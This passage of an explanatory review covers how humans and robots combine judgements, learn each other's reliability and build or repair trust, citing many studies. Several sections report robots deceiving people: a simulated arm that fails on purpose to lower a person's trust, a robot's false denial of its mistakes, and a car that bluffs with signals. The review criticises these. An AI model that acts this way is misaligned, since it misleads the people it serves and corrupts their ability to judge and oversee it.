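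A second experiment replaced the robot with a human co-leader, who secretly used the same scheduling software. Participants liked and trusted the human more than earlier participants had the robot. But the amount of authority affected their ratings much less, so the earlier participants' enthusiasm for handing over the planning may have been partly enthusiasm for a capable robot.

The experiment does not show that workers don't want authority. The robot had a near-optimal scheduling algorithm, so participants who gave up control also got a better plan and avoided a tedious job, which one of them called a headache. They were mostly students and young professionals with no reason to fear that a robot would replace them, and each took part in only one 90-minute session. Gombolay and colleagues call for a longer study of manufacturing workers.

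These results are more consistent with the joystick experiments than they first appear. People tended to prefer keeping control when grasping a cup, which is fairly easy, and welcomed more help with the harder fork task. Assigning sixteen subtasks to three workers under time limits is harder still. People seem most willing to give up control of the parts of a task that they find laborious.

They may become less aware of the situation by doing so. Javdani and colleagues cite a later study by Gombolay's group in which this happened when the machine assigned the goals. A person who lets the arm assign all the clearing may save several minutes, but she will be less prepared to judge its proposal about the wine glass.

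## Combining the human's judgement with the machine's

A person and a robot arm can have the same goal but reach different conclusions about a fact. Suppose the gripper has closed round the stem of the wine glass, and the grip is either sound or about to slip. The arm judges this from its sensor readings, and the person from a good view of the stem. In the off-switch game, the person's answer was final. Another way to decide is to treat both judgements as evidence, weigh them, and act on the result.

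### Adding the log odds

Opinions are easiest to weigh using odds. A probability of 0.8 equals odds of 4 to 1. By Bayes' rule, an opinion multiplies the odds that the grip is sound by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of hearing that opinion if the grip is sound divided by the probability of hearing it if the grip is unsound. If the person is right 80% of the time whether or not the grip is sound, her saying "sound" multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.2 = 4. The same verdict from an arm that is right 90% of the time multiplies them by 0.9/0.1 = 9.

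If their errors are independent, so that a mistake by one makes a mistake by the other no more likely, the two ratios multiply. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log(posterior odds) = log(prior odds) ± log(r_H/(1 − r_H)) ± log(r_M/(1 − r_M))

Here r_H and r_M are the human's and the machine's accuracy, and each sign is plus for "sound" and minus for "unsound". With natural logarithms, the person's opinion has a weight of 1.39 and the arm's 2.20.

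Suppose the prior odds are even. If the person and the arm both classify the grip as sound, the odds that it is are 36 to 1, or about 97%. If they disagree, the odds favour the arm's verdict by 9 to 4, or about 69%. The best rule is therefore always to follow the arm. The pair is then right when both are right (72% of the time) and when only the arm is right (18%), for a total of 90%, the same as the arm alone.

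The person's opinion never changes the verdict, but it can change what the team should do. With the usual scores for the glass, the arm should lift it only if the probability that the grip is sound is above 3/4. When the arm's verdict is "sound" and the person disagrees, that probability is only 69%. An arm that follows its own verdict averages 0.45 × 3 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.9 per glass. If the arm lifts the glass only when its verdict and the person's opinion are both "sound", and the person takes it otherwise, the team averages 0.36 × 3 − 0.01 × 9 = 0.99. This rule classifies only 85% of grips correctly, but it avoids most of the breakages.

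### Beating the better judge

A human and a machine achieve complementarity when they do better together than either does alone. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) defines this in terms of error, measured over a set of cases. If only accuracy counts and the prior odds are even, two verdicts of fixed reliability can't achieve it, because the one with the larger weight always decides the outcome. A third judge would help, because two people who are each right 80% of the time can outvote the arm by 16 to 9 when they agree. The three together are right 92.8% of the time, compared with 90% for the arm alone.

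With only two judges, it helps if they report how confident they are. Suppose the person is sure in half the cases and right in 96% of them, and unsure in the other half and right in 64% of them. She still averages 80%. But when she is sure, the odds that she is right are 24 to 1, better than the arm's 9 to 1. Following her when she is sure and the arm when she isn't gives the right answer 93% of the time.

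The same approach works if the arm's errors cluster in recognisable cases. If a fifth of the glasses are wet, and the arm is right about 98% of the dry ones but only 58% of the wet ones, its average is again 90%. A pair that follows the arm on dry glasses and the person on wet ones scores 94.4%. Neither has to express confidence, but one of them has to notice that the glass is wet.

The pair can gain most when each party has a different piece of information. Suppose they need to know whether a dark-tinted glass still has wine in it. Half of the household's glasses weigh 200 grams and half weigh 300, and a serving of wine weighs 100. The arm's sensor reads 300 grams, so the glass is either a light one with wine in it or a heavy one without. The person knows that it is a heavy one but can't see inside. Each alone would put the probability of wine at one half, and adding their log odds gives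 0, which is still one half. If they share the sensor reading and the type of glass instead of their probabilities, they can be certain that the glass is empty.

Pooling can produce an answer that neither party proposed, which *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* treats as a difference between complementarity and mere reliance. For example, a person and a robot arm may be judging whether a glass belongs to Alice, Bob or Carol, who are equally likely beforehand. The person's probabilities are 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05, and the arm's are 0.05, 0.45 and 0.50, so the person would name Alice and the arm would name Carol. If their evidence is independent, multiplying the two probabilities for each owner and rescaling the results to sum to 1 gives Bob about 80%.

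### Shared errors

The examples so far have mostly treated the person's errors as unrelated to the arm's. In practice, the same dim light might cause both to make mistakes. Suppose she is still right 80% of the time and the arm 90%, but they are both wrong in 8% of cases rather than 2%. They are then both right in 78% of cases, only the arm is right in 12%, and only the person is right in 2%.

Agreement between the person and the arm is now much weaker evidence. When they agree, they are right 78 times out of 86, or about 91% of the time, but adding their log odds would still give 97%. An adviser who always knew which of them to follow would now be right 92% of the time rather than 98%. Lifting the glass only when both approve no longer helps either. When the arm judges the glass sound and the person disagrees, the arm is right six times out of seven, so it should lift the glass anyway, and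 the team is back to 0.9 per glass.

For the same reason, a second copy of the machine is a poor substitute for the person, even though the copy is more accurate than the person. If both copies make the same mistakes, using them together is no more accurate than using one.

A designer also has to estimate the accuracies. If the person judged eight out of ten test grips correctly and the arm nine, and all accuracies were equally likely beforehand, there is still about a 29% chance that the person is the better judge. Steyvers and colleagues gave conditions for a human-AI team to outperform several humans or several models. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) notes that their analysis assumes the parameters are known, and studies what happens when they are not.

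### What experiments have found

The largest test of complementarity before the spread of generative AI is *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of humans alone, AI alone and the two together. Most of the AI systems were software advisers rather than robots. The meta-analysis expresses the experiments' 370 effect sizes as Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two average scores in units of their standard deviation.

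| Combination compared with the better party alone | g |
|---|---|
| All tasks | −0.23 |
| Deciding between set options | −0.27 |
| Creating open-ended content | +0.19 |
| Human better than AI | +0.46 |
| AI better than human | −0.54 |

The combinations did much better than humans alone (g = 0.64). So the AI usually helped people, but using the stronger of the two alone would have been better still. The gain in creative tasks is based on only 34 effect sizes and might be due to chance, although the difference between creative tasks and decisions was significant.

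The Bayesian rule never does worse than the better judge, so something else must explain the losses. In over 95% of the systems, a human made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, so the human weighed the two judgements. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the problem with an earlier study that used the same design for several tasks. When participants tried to spot fake hotel reviews, they were right 55% of the time alone, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. Participants would have done better by accepting every answer from the AI. When the task was to classify birds, people were right 81% of the time alone, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves.

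The results behind these averages vary widely, and the factors in the table only partly explain why. The comparison is also slightly harsh, because it uses whichever party did better in the experiment, which a designer may not know in advance. The meta-analysis couldn't include tasks that neither party can do alone, such as lifting a tray that needs someone at each end.

Telling people how confident the AI was, or explaining its answers, made no significant difference on average. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, think this is because participants had little chance to learn. They reanalysed the same 74 papers and found that a typical study had a single session of about 30 trials, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were correct. Only ten papers included conditions with such feedback.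 When participants got both explanations and feedback, the human and AI together tended to beat the better of the two alone (g = 0.30), but with explanations only, they did worse (g = −0.31). The first figure comes from only 24 effect sizes and is compatible with no gain. None of the studies varied the feedback experimentally, so other differences between them may be responsible.

At the table, the person finds out whether the arm's grip will hold only when she lets it lift the glass. A person who starts out too sceptical may therefore stay that way, because she keeps taking the glass herself.

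### Results with newer models

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, collected 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers on generative AI. Combinations again outperformed humans alone (g = 0.53) but fell short of the better party alone (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 effect sizes, because most of the experiments did not measure the AI alone. It is lower than the −0.23 in the earlier meta-analysis, but the margins of error overlap, and removing outlying experiments brings it to −0.20.

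This time, people did improve more on their solo performance when the AI gave explanations. Combinations also did better when humans and AI handled different sub-tasks, which is delegation rather than pooling. Both results are exploratory. AI agents searched for papers, read them and extracted the data for the new analysis, and humans checked only 30 papers at each stage, so the analysis probably contains some errors that a conventional review would have caught.

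Since people often weigh advice badly, a formula could combine the judgements instead. Berger and colleagues say that statistically combining independent human and AI judgements reliably beats either alone. But Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, found almost no gain on harder material. They assembled 1,886 questions that tested knowledge and skill at fact-checking, reading long texts and detecting deception. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI language model, and over 420 people recruited online answered them separately. A rule then chose the human or AI answer to each question, based on how confident each party was.

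On the test questions, the AI was right 68.9% of the time and the majority of human respondents 49.9%. The best rule for combining their answers scored 69.3%. The majority was right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, so even a perfect rule could have reached only about 78%. If the errors had been unrelated, the majority would have been right on about half of the AI's mistakes, or 15.5% of all questions. The AI's confidence was also a poor guide to which of its answers were wrong, and on the deception questions it was no better than chance.

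Xu and colleagues also showed people the AI's two most likely answers, with explanations, for some of the questions on which it was least confident. Human accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the AI's 37.7%. The gain was 17.4 percentage points on questions the AI got right but only 5.3 points on those it got wrong, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. Seeing the AI's answers made people's errors more like the AI's. A designer who wants to pool the two opinions should therefore collect the person's answer before showing them the machine's.

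The participants were not experts, the model was far from the strongest available in 2026, and the study was much too small to distinguish a gain of 0.4 points from zero. Xu and colleagues still see some potential in the kinds of errors each party made. In one set of deception questions, people detected social manipulation while the AI detected technical threats. A rule based on the type of case, like the one for wet and dry glasses, might do better than one based on confidence.

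Complementarity does occur with newer models. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), participants decided how much stock to order. A standard algorithm always made a first recommendation, which then went to a person, to a language model, or to the model and then the person. The last arrangement scored 0.534 on average, about 10% above the 0.484 of the better alternative, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. Ordering stock is a decision task, so combining human and machine judgement does not always cause a loss in such tasks, even though it does on average.

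### Suggestions from a source of unknown reliability

The log-odds rule needs to know in advance how reliable each party is. A robot can instead learn this as it goes. In Asmar and Kochenderfer (2025), *Learning to Trust*, a software agent receives suggestions about what to do and treats them as observations in a POMDP. The suggester's reliability is part of the hidden state. The probability that she suggests act σ in state s is

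p(σ | s, λ) ∝ exp(λQ(s, σ))

where Q(s, σ) is the long-run value of the act and λ is her reliability, which works like β in the first section, with random suggestions at λ = 0. If three acts are worth 5, 4 and 3, a suggester with λ = 1 recommends them with probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

Each suggestion changes the agent's beliefs about both the world and the suggester. Suppose the arm is 90% sure of its grip on the glass and thinks the person is equally likely to have λ = 0 or λ = 1. With the usual scores for the glass, she tells the arm to leave it. Someone with λ = 0 chooses at random and would say this half the time. Someone with λ = 1 would say it about 5% of the time if the grip is sound and almost always if it is not. The probability that the grip is sound therefore falls to 0.77, and the probability that λ = 1 falls from 0.5 to 0.22. The arm partly believes her and partly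 concludes that she is choosing at random. Since 0.77 is just above the threshold of 3/4, it goes ahead. If it had been certain that λ was 1, the probability of a sound grip would have fallen to 0.30 and it would have stopped.

If she says "leave it" a second time, the probability of a sound grip falls to 0.64 and the arm stops. This is sensible if she has looked again. But if she is only repeating herself, the arm has counted the same evidence twice. This is the problem of shared errors, but within one person. The model treats her suggestions as independent given the true state, so it can't represent someone who is consistently mistaken.

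Asmar and Kochenderfer tested the method in simulations with artificial suggesters. In one game, where the agent has to catch a moving opponent on a grid, it scored −10.7 without suggestions. With a suggester at λ = 1, an agent that followed every suggestion scored −13.7, while one that learned the suggester's reliability scored −8.0. At λ = 5, the two agents scored −3.3 and −2.8 respectively. Another version allows for a small chance at every step that the suggester's reliability has changed, for example because an operator is tired. It recovered faster when good suggestions turned bad.

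The agent can also ask for suggestions. When the suggester was random, an agent that assumed it was good asked almost 22 times per round of the pursuit game and did much worse than an agent that never asked. The learning agent asked only once in every three rounds. But in a second game, where each request reduced the score by one point, the learning agent never asked, even when the suggester was excellent. With that suggester, an agent that assumed the suggestions were good scored 11.8 points, compared with 10.2 without any help. The learning agent didn't expect enough benefit to make a first request, so it never learned how useful the suggestions were.

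### Arguing about it

A suggestion gives the arm an action but no reason for it. If the person says "leave it" because the stem has a crack on the side the camera can't see, she could also tell the arm about the crack. For *A study measuring the impact of shared decision making*, Azhar and Sklar (2016) built a system in which a person and a robot exchange reasons through menus and scripted text. An argument consists of a conclusion and the facts and rules that support it, and neither party may assert anything it can't support. Two arguments conflict if the conclusion of one contradicts the conclusion or a premise of the other.

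The robot stores its own beliefs and a record of what it takes the person to believe. For any given statement, comparing the two determines what kind of dialogue it can start:

| | She accepts it | She rejects it | Her view is unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot accepts it | None | Persuasion | Information-seeking |
| Robot rejects it | Persuasion | None | Information-seeking |
| Robot has no view | Information-seeking | Information-seeking | Inquiry |

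In an information-seeking dialogue, one party asks for something the other seems to know. In an inquiry, both look for an answer that neither has, as the person and the arm would have to do with the tinted glass.

In one exchange from the experiment, the participant wanted the robot to search rooms 3, 4, 6 and 5, in that order, and the robot proposed 4, 5, 6 and 3. The participant asked why. The robot replied that its route had a lower cost, and the participant agreed. If the participant had refused, the robot would have followed the human plan. This method differs from Bayesian pooling because it assigns no weight to either opinion and the human wins every unresolved dispute. But the robot can still change the human's mind by giving a good reason, even if it has been unreliable before.

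Sixty people, mostly undergraduates, played a treasure hunt with this robot and with another that only obeyed. The team had to decide which rooms to search, in what order, and whether the robot's pictures showed treasure. Teams with the arguing robot took longer to plan but then finished faster, travelled less and scored more points. Participants also trusted the arguing robot more and found it easier to work with. All of these differences were significant at the 1% level. Participants did not report significantly more effort with the arguing robot.

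It isn't clear how much of this was due to the arguing, because the arguing robot also supplied its own route plan, whereas participants with the obedient robot had to plan the order of the rooms themselves. Azhar and Sklar did not test a robot that displayed its preferred route and then obeyed, which might have done just as well.

People may also dislike being contradicted. Jeong and Hoffman (2020), in *Face-work for Human-Agent Joint Decision-Making*, designed a simulated arm that ranks objects together with a person and multiplies the value of each move by a score for tact. A move that puts an object where both parties wanted it scores 2, and one that directly reverses the person's last move scores 0. This may keep the conversation pleasant, but it also keeps the arm from acting on its own ranking where that differs from the person's. For example, if the person took a cracked glass off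 the list of things to throw away, the arm would not put it straight back.

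## Trust as a variable in the robot's decision

Most of the models so far treat the person's trust in the robot arm as a fixed number, but it changes as she watches the arm work. Someone who has just seen the arm lift three bottles without trouble is more likely to leave the wine glass to it, so it may make sense for the arm to start with the bottles.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Trust is a person's expectation that the robot will succeed or act well when she stands to lose if it doesn't. Reliance is the observable act of leaving something to the robot, whatever she expects of it. Trustworthiness is how far the robot deserves her trust.

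Wagner, Robinette and Howard (2018), in *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon*, define trust in a similar way and derive four conditions for a choice to involve it. The person's result must (1) depend on what the other party does if she takes the risk, but (2) not depend on it if she declines. She must also (3) rank a risk that turns out well above declining, and declining above a risk that turns out badly, and (4) think it sufficiently likely that the risk will turn out well.

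Leaving the glass to the arm meets these conditions for trust if she thinks well enough of the arm. But she can rely on it to clear the bottles without trusting it at all, because the team loses nothing if it drops one. A designer will therefore learn little about people's trust by counting how often they let the arm clear bottles.

People can also rely on a robot they have stopped trusting. In one of Wagner and colleagues' online experiments, a robot offered to guide participants through a maze, and they earned a bonus for getting out quickly. After the robot guided them badly, participants reported less trust, but the number who chose it for a second maze fell by only 30%. Many used it again because they considered it better than no guide. When the researchers presented the maze as an emergency that participants would survive only by finding the exit in time, a single failure reduced the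 number who chose the robot by 50%, roughly in line with the trust participants reported.

Theories of trustworthiness usually divide it into several parts. *Artificial Trust in Mutually Adaptive Human-Machine Teams* (Centeio Jorge, de Visser and colleagues, 2024) compares three standard models, including one made up of ability, benevolence and integrity. All three cover whether the other party can do the task and whether it will. Engineers often consider only ability. Chen and colleagues, for instance, assume that people do not expect the robot to deceive them, so their trust depends mainly on how capable it seems.

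Many philosophers think trust requires more than an expectation of success. Annette Baier argued in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) that trust can be betrayed, while reliance alone can only be disappointed. In her example, Immanuel Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down. On this view, the person only relies on the arm, and any trust she has is in the people who built it.

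The engineering notion of trust is the more useful one for predicting whether she will stop the arm. The philosophical notion matters if the robot misleads her, because her complaint is then about more than a bad forecast.

### How the trust-POMDP works

Chen and colleagues include trust in a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). The visible part of the state is the set of objects still on the table, and the hidden part is the person's trust θ, on a scale from 1 to 7. The robot updates its probabilities for θ when the person intervenes or lets it continue.

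Two formulas connect her trust to her choice:

b = S(γθ + η)

P = S(b r_S + (1 − b) r_F)

Here b is her belief that the robot will succeed with a particular kind of object, γ and η are constants for that object, r_S and r_F are the scores for success and failure, and P is the probability that she lets the robot continue. The function S(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. In the second formula, S is the softmax rule, which also described the error-prone human in the off-switch game.

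Suppose γ is 0.8 and η is −2 for the glass. At a trust level of 3, she believes the arm has a 60% chance of success. Letting it continue is worth about −1.8 to her, so she lets it continue only 14% of the time. At level 6, she believes the chance is 94% and lets it continue 91% of the time.

A third formula describes how her trust changes:

θ′ ~ N(αθ + β, σ)

Her new trust θ′ follows a normal distribution whose mean depends on her old trust. The constants α, β and σ depend on the object and on whether the robot succeeded, the robot failed or she intervened. Chen and colleagues estimated them using data from 222 people who cleared a table online with a robot shown in videos. After each object, participants answered four questions, such as how far they could count on the robot to do its job. Successes raised trust, failures lowered it, and interventions left it unchanged or slightly lower.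 The more people trusted the robot, the more a failure lowered their trust and the less a success raised it.

For example, suppose that a success with a bottle moves average trust from θ to 0.8θ + 1.4 and a failure moves it to 0.6θ + 0.6. A person at level 3 then rises to 3.8 or falls to 2.4, while a person at level 6 rises to 6.2 or falls to 4.2. If the person at level 3 watches the arm clear all three bottles, her trust rises to about 5, and the chance that she lets it continue with the glass rises from 14% to about 82%.

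Since a bottle is worth only 1 point, the choice formula limits P to S(1), or 73%, even if she is certain that the arm will succeed. But in the later experiments, people let the arm take bottles even when they trusted it little. The formula would need an extra parameter, like β in the first section, to set how closely people follow the scores.

Chen and colleagues also fitted a simpler model in which b is a constant for each kind of object and trust plays no role. The model with trust fitted better, with a log-likelihood of −153.37 rather than −156.40, which makes the observed choices about 21 times as probable. But it also has three extra parameters, or four counting the one for noise in the questionnaire, and extra parameters improve the fit even if they represent nothing real. The Akaike information criterion (AIC), a standard correction, in effect subtracts one point of log-likelihood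 per parameter, which cancels the gain of 3.03. These data are therefore weak evidence that a robot needs to model trust to predict what people will do.

### Starting with the bottles

The experiments provide better evidence that a robot benefits from planning with the model. Chen and colleagues compared a trust-aware robot, which planned with the model, to a "myopic" robot, which assumed that people's beliefs never change. The myopic robot reached for the glass first, then the can, then the bottles. The trust-aware robot started with the bottles and left the glass until last. Both robots always succeeded, so the team lost points whenever a person intervened.

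| | Online | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 201 | 20 |
| Reduction in interventions on the can | 54% | 100% |
| Reduction in interventions on the glass | 31% | 71% |

Teams with the trust-aware robot scored significantly more points in both experiments (p = 0.006 online and 0.004 with the real robot). The test statistics imply a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations online and 1.5 with the real robot, though the second figure is very uncertain because that experiment had ten people in each group.

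Average trust over the task did not differ significantly between the two robots, even though people intervened less with the trust-aware one. Chen and colleagues attribute this partly to a primacy effect, in which the same success raises trust more if it comes early. When people let the myopic robot move the glass at the start, their trust in it rose a lot. The model captures the primacy effect only partly, because it accounts for the person's current trust and the latest outcome but not for how early that outcome came.

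Neither experiment included a robot that always cleared the bottles first without estimating anyone's trust. Such a robot might have done just as well, since both robots were perfectly reliable and more trust was always better.

### Failing on purpose

More trust is not better if the robot is bad at the task. Chen and colleagues simulated an arm that drops the glass 90% of the time. Letting it continue has an expected value of 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 9 = −7.8, so the person should take the glass herself. The best policy for this arm was to reach for the glass at the start, when she was most likely to stop it.

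They then let the arm fail on purpose with any object and reduced the score for a bottle to 0.3. The arm reached for the can first to test how much the person trusted it. If she took the can, it estimated that her trust was already low and did not fail on purpose. If she let it continue, it deliberately failed with the bottles to make her more likely to stop it when it reached for the glass.

The can is a better test of trust than a bottle because she has something to lose if the arm fails with it. Suppose her trust is equally likely to be 3 or 6, and the constants from the glass example apply to every object. If she leaves the can to the arm, the probability that her trust is 6 rises from 50% to 68%, compared with only 53% if she leaves a bottle to it.

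Over 10,000 simulated runs, this policy scored an average of −1.36, compared with −1.65 for a policy that maximised trust. The difference is statistically significant, but the reduced score for the bottles makes deliberate failure look more attractive. Dropping three bottles worth 0.3 each gives up 0.9 points, so it is worthwhile if it makes her at least 12 percentage points more likely to take the glass. At the original score of 1 per bottle, the increase would have to be at least 38 percentage points. Chen and colleagues did not test deliberate failure on people.

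### Is this manipulation?

If an arm did this in someone's kitchen, she could reasonably object that it had manipulated her. The arm drops bottles it could easily lift so that she will think it is clumsy. This makes her belief about the glass more accurate, but only by giving her a false belief about the bottles. If she found out, she might well feel betrayed, and her complaint would be against the people who designed the arm to do this.

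The trick benefits her according to the team's scores, but the designers chose those scores, and people often object to being tricked even for their own good.

They could also point out that everything the arm does affects her trust, so it can't avoid influencing her. An arm that starts with the bottles to build trust is also choosing what she sees, but its successful lifts are evidence of what it can do. She could learn why it started with the bottles and still count those successes in its favour. The deliberate failures would lose their effect as soon as she learned the reason for them.

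Faking failures also creates a practical problem, because the trust-POMDP assumes that people believe every failure is real. If a person catches the arm faking one, she may doubt the others, including the real ones, and the formula would no longer describe her trust.

The designers could change the arm so that it didn't need to deceive her. Their best defence is that the arm Chen and colleagues used cannot speak and so has no other way of warning her. If they added a warning light and she heeded it, the arm would score 0 on the glass without deceiving anyone. It would also score 0 if it were free to leave the glass alone, but in the simulation it has to reach for every object that remains on the table.

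### Influencing people openly

A robot can also influence people through signals whose meaning it has made public. Peng, Driggs-Campbell and Dong (2025), in *Trust-Aware Embodied Bayesian Persuasion for Mixed-Autonomy*, apply this idea to an autonomous car and a human driver who reach a junction at the same time. Before they meet, the car commits to a policy that specifies how often it will nudge forward when it intends to go and how often when it intends to wait. The driver knows the policy. Her belief that the car will go after she sees a nudge is

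p = (1 − θ)p₀ + θp_B

where p₀ is her belief beforehand, p_B is the belief that Bayes' rule would give her, and θ is her trust in the signal, from 0 to 1.

Suppose that p₀ is 0.2. If the driver goes without checking, she gets 1 if the car waits and −4 if it goes. If she checks first, she gets −1 if the car waits and 0 if it goes. She should check if p is at least 1/3. Even a nudge that always means "go" only raises p to 0.2 + 0.8θ, so she should not check after any signal if her trust θ is below 1/6. Peng and colleagues prove that such a minimum level of trust exists in general.

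In their model, the car's objective always favors the driver checking, so the car has an incentive to bluff by nudging her when it plans to wait. If she trusts it fully, it can nudge every time it plans to go and half the time when it plans to wait. After a nudge, the probability that it plans to go is then exactly 1/3, just enough to make her check. The car can bluff less often when she trusts it less. If her trust θ is 0.5, it can bluff only about 29% of the time when it plans to wait.

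Peng and colleagues describe their method as a transparent alternative to manipulation, and it eliminated collisions in their traffic simulation. However, the method is transparent only if other drivers know the car's policy, and few people read about the policy of a car they don't own. The model also assumes that the car has an accurate estimate of the other driver's trust and that this trust stays constant during the encounter.

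The robot arm and the person share a score, so the arm gains nothing by misleading her. If its light comes on exactly when it is likely to drop something, she can take the glass and leave the bottles to the arm. But a machine whose designers rewarded it for being used would gain by overstating its confidence.

### More than one kind of trust

Chen and colleagues use a single number to represent all of a person's trust in their robot arm, so the arm can't lower her trust in its handling of the glass without lowering her trust in it generally. They acknowledge that several dimensions might describe trust better.

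*Robot Capability and Intention in Trust-based Decisions across Tasks* (Xie, Bodala and colleagues, 2019) separates what people think a robot can do from what they think it is trying to do. In the study, 400 people decided whether to let a simulated drone choose its own targets or give up a few points to steer it. The drones differed in how well they handled bad weather and in how much risk they took to reach more targets. Participants first saw the drone's results in a search task, then decided whether to trust it with mapping and firefighting.

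Both judgements affected whether participants left the task to the drone, but the effect of the drone's apparent intentions depended on participants' own preferences. Participants who liked risk were more willing to leave the task to a drone that seemed to like it too, while cautious participants were less willing to leave it to such a drone. A model that used only overall trust ratings predicted these decisions much less well than the full model, by about 41 points of log-likelihood after correcting for extra parameters. This is far stronger evidence for the extra variables than Chen and colleagues found for a single trust variable.

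Half of the participants believed that another person was steering the drone, although it behaved the same way for both groups. They reported more trust than the others but did not delegate to the drone significantly more often. Xie and colleagues conclude that a robot needs to track more than overall trust to predict what people will do.

*A Mental Model Based Theory of Trust* (Zahedi, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2023) treats trust as relative to a "contract", a standard of performance the person expects of the robot. The person considers several models of how the robot might work, and her trust depends on the average probability, over these models, that the robot will meet the contract. In the paper's example, an office robot has to make coffee, but the coffee is on a high shelf. The robot might be able to reach the shelf, have a gadget for reaching it, have to fetch coffee from another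 office, or be unable to get any.

Suppose the supervisor considers all four equally likely and wants the coffee quickly. If their chances of delivering it quickly are 0.9, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, the average chance is 0.3. If she only wants coffee eventually, and the three that can get some are certain to succeed, the average is 0.75. She can therefore trust the same robot to different degrees, depending on the contract.

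Zahedi and colleagues call trust appropriate when the probability the person assigns to the robot meeting the contract equals the true probability. If this robot has the gadget, the true probability for quick coffee is 0.2, so her trust is slightly too high. The robot can correct it by showing her the gadget. The arm could also explain that its gripper slips on thin stems, which would lower her trust in it with the glass but not with the bottles.

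A robot can also estimate how far to trust a person. Centeio Jorge and colleagues call this artificial trust and suggest that it should cover the person's willingness to do a task as well as her ability. If she can take the greasy can but never does, the arm should plan to take it. In one of Wagner and colleagues' experiments, a robot repeatedly invested chips with a human partner, who decided how many to return. When the partner returned everything as a sign of trust, a robot that recognised the sign invested more, and both ended up with 6 chips per round. A robot that missed the sign ended up with 4 and its partner with 2. The partner was an experimenter following a script, so this shows only that the method can work.

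### Repairing trust after a failure

Most models predict that a failure lowers trust, but trust sometimes recovers even if the robot does not improve. In *Do Mistakes Matter?* (2024), a robot made deliberate errors while washing people in bed. Younger adults' trust fell at first, then returned to its original level although the errors continued. A model in which every failure lowers trust can't produce this pattern.

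What the robot communicates after a failure may also affect trust. In *Human-Robot Interaction and Perceived Irrationality* (2024), 84% of participants reported more trust when the robot admitted its errors. Even so, participants who had seen five or more errors tended to have lower trust after the experiment.

Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery*, tested how a robot's message after a failure affects people's trust in it. In an online simulation of a hospital, participants either sent a robot to deliver medicine or steered it themselves. The robot succeeded 75% of the time when it went alone. After a failure, it gave a short explanation, gave a longer one that also described the remedy, apologised and promised to do better, or denied having made a mistake. The researchers treated trust as a hidden state, either high or low,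 and estimated from participants' choices how likely each message was to change it.

| After a failure | High trust stays high | Low trust becomes high |
|---|---|---|
| Denial | 0.88 | 0 |
| Short explanation | 0.83 | 0 |
| Long explanation | 0.74 | 0.10 |
| Apology and promise | 0.67 | 0.04 |

Denial was the best response for preserving trust, and a long explanation was the best for restoring it. A successful delivery restored trust about twice as often as a long explanation, with probability 0.21. The estimates come from only 16 people, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

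The experiment's scores also raise the question of whether the robot should have repaired trust at all. A successful delivery by the robot scored 50 and a failed one −100, so with a 75% success rate, sending it scored 0.75 × 50 − 0.25 × 100 = 12.5 on average. Steering it by hand always scored 30. The robot would have had to succeed about 87% of the time to match that. In terms of points, participants with low trust were right to steer by hand, and any message that persuaded them to send the robot again lowered their expected score by 17.5 points per delivery. The scores leave out the effort of steering, but avoiding that effort would have to be worth more than 17.5 points per delivery to justify the repair.

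Mangalindan and colleagues advise against denial when the robot is at fault. A false denial preserves trust by misleading the person. The arm's deliberate failures also mislead her, but a false denial makes her less likely to protect herself.

### When people follow a robot anyway

Overtrust is trust that exceeds the robot's trustworthiness. *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) reports the best-known experiment on it. According to Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016), a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" led 42 volunteers, most of them students, to a conference room. For some volunteers, it first went into the wrong room and drove in circles. For others, it stopped, and an experimenter said it had broken down. The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When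 the volunteers opened the door, the robot pointed them to an exit at the back of the building instead of the marked exit they had come in through.

All 13 people whose robot had made no mistakes followed it. According to Wagner and colleagues, 27 of the 29 whose robot had failed in some way followed it or stood by it. Some people followed the robot's directions even towards a dark room blocked by furniture. The result surprised the researchers, because participants in their online simulations had been much less willing to follow a robot that had already made mistakes.

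It isn't clear that these people trusted the robot. Afterwards, 81% agreed that following it meant they trusted it, but Wagner and colleagues suspect that the participants inferred this from having followed it. Many had not noticed the exit sign. Others had assumed the smoke was part of the experiment or did not feel in immediate danger. Under Wagner and colleagues' own conditions for trust, someone who sees only one way out is not choosing to take a risk, so she may be relying on the robot without trusting it.

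Later work on evacuation supports the interpretation that participants in the original experiment followed the robot because it was the most obvious guide available. In a simulation described in *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (2023), the robot pointed to one exit while groups of people ran towards another, and most participants followed the crowd.

People also defer to robots when they clearly have a choice. Wagner and colleagues describe a study by other researchers in which a robot asked people to let it into a locked dormitory. Of the fifteen people who recognised that it might be carrying a bomb, thirteen let it in.

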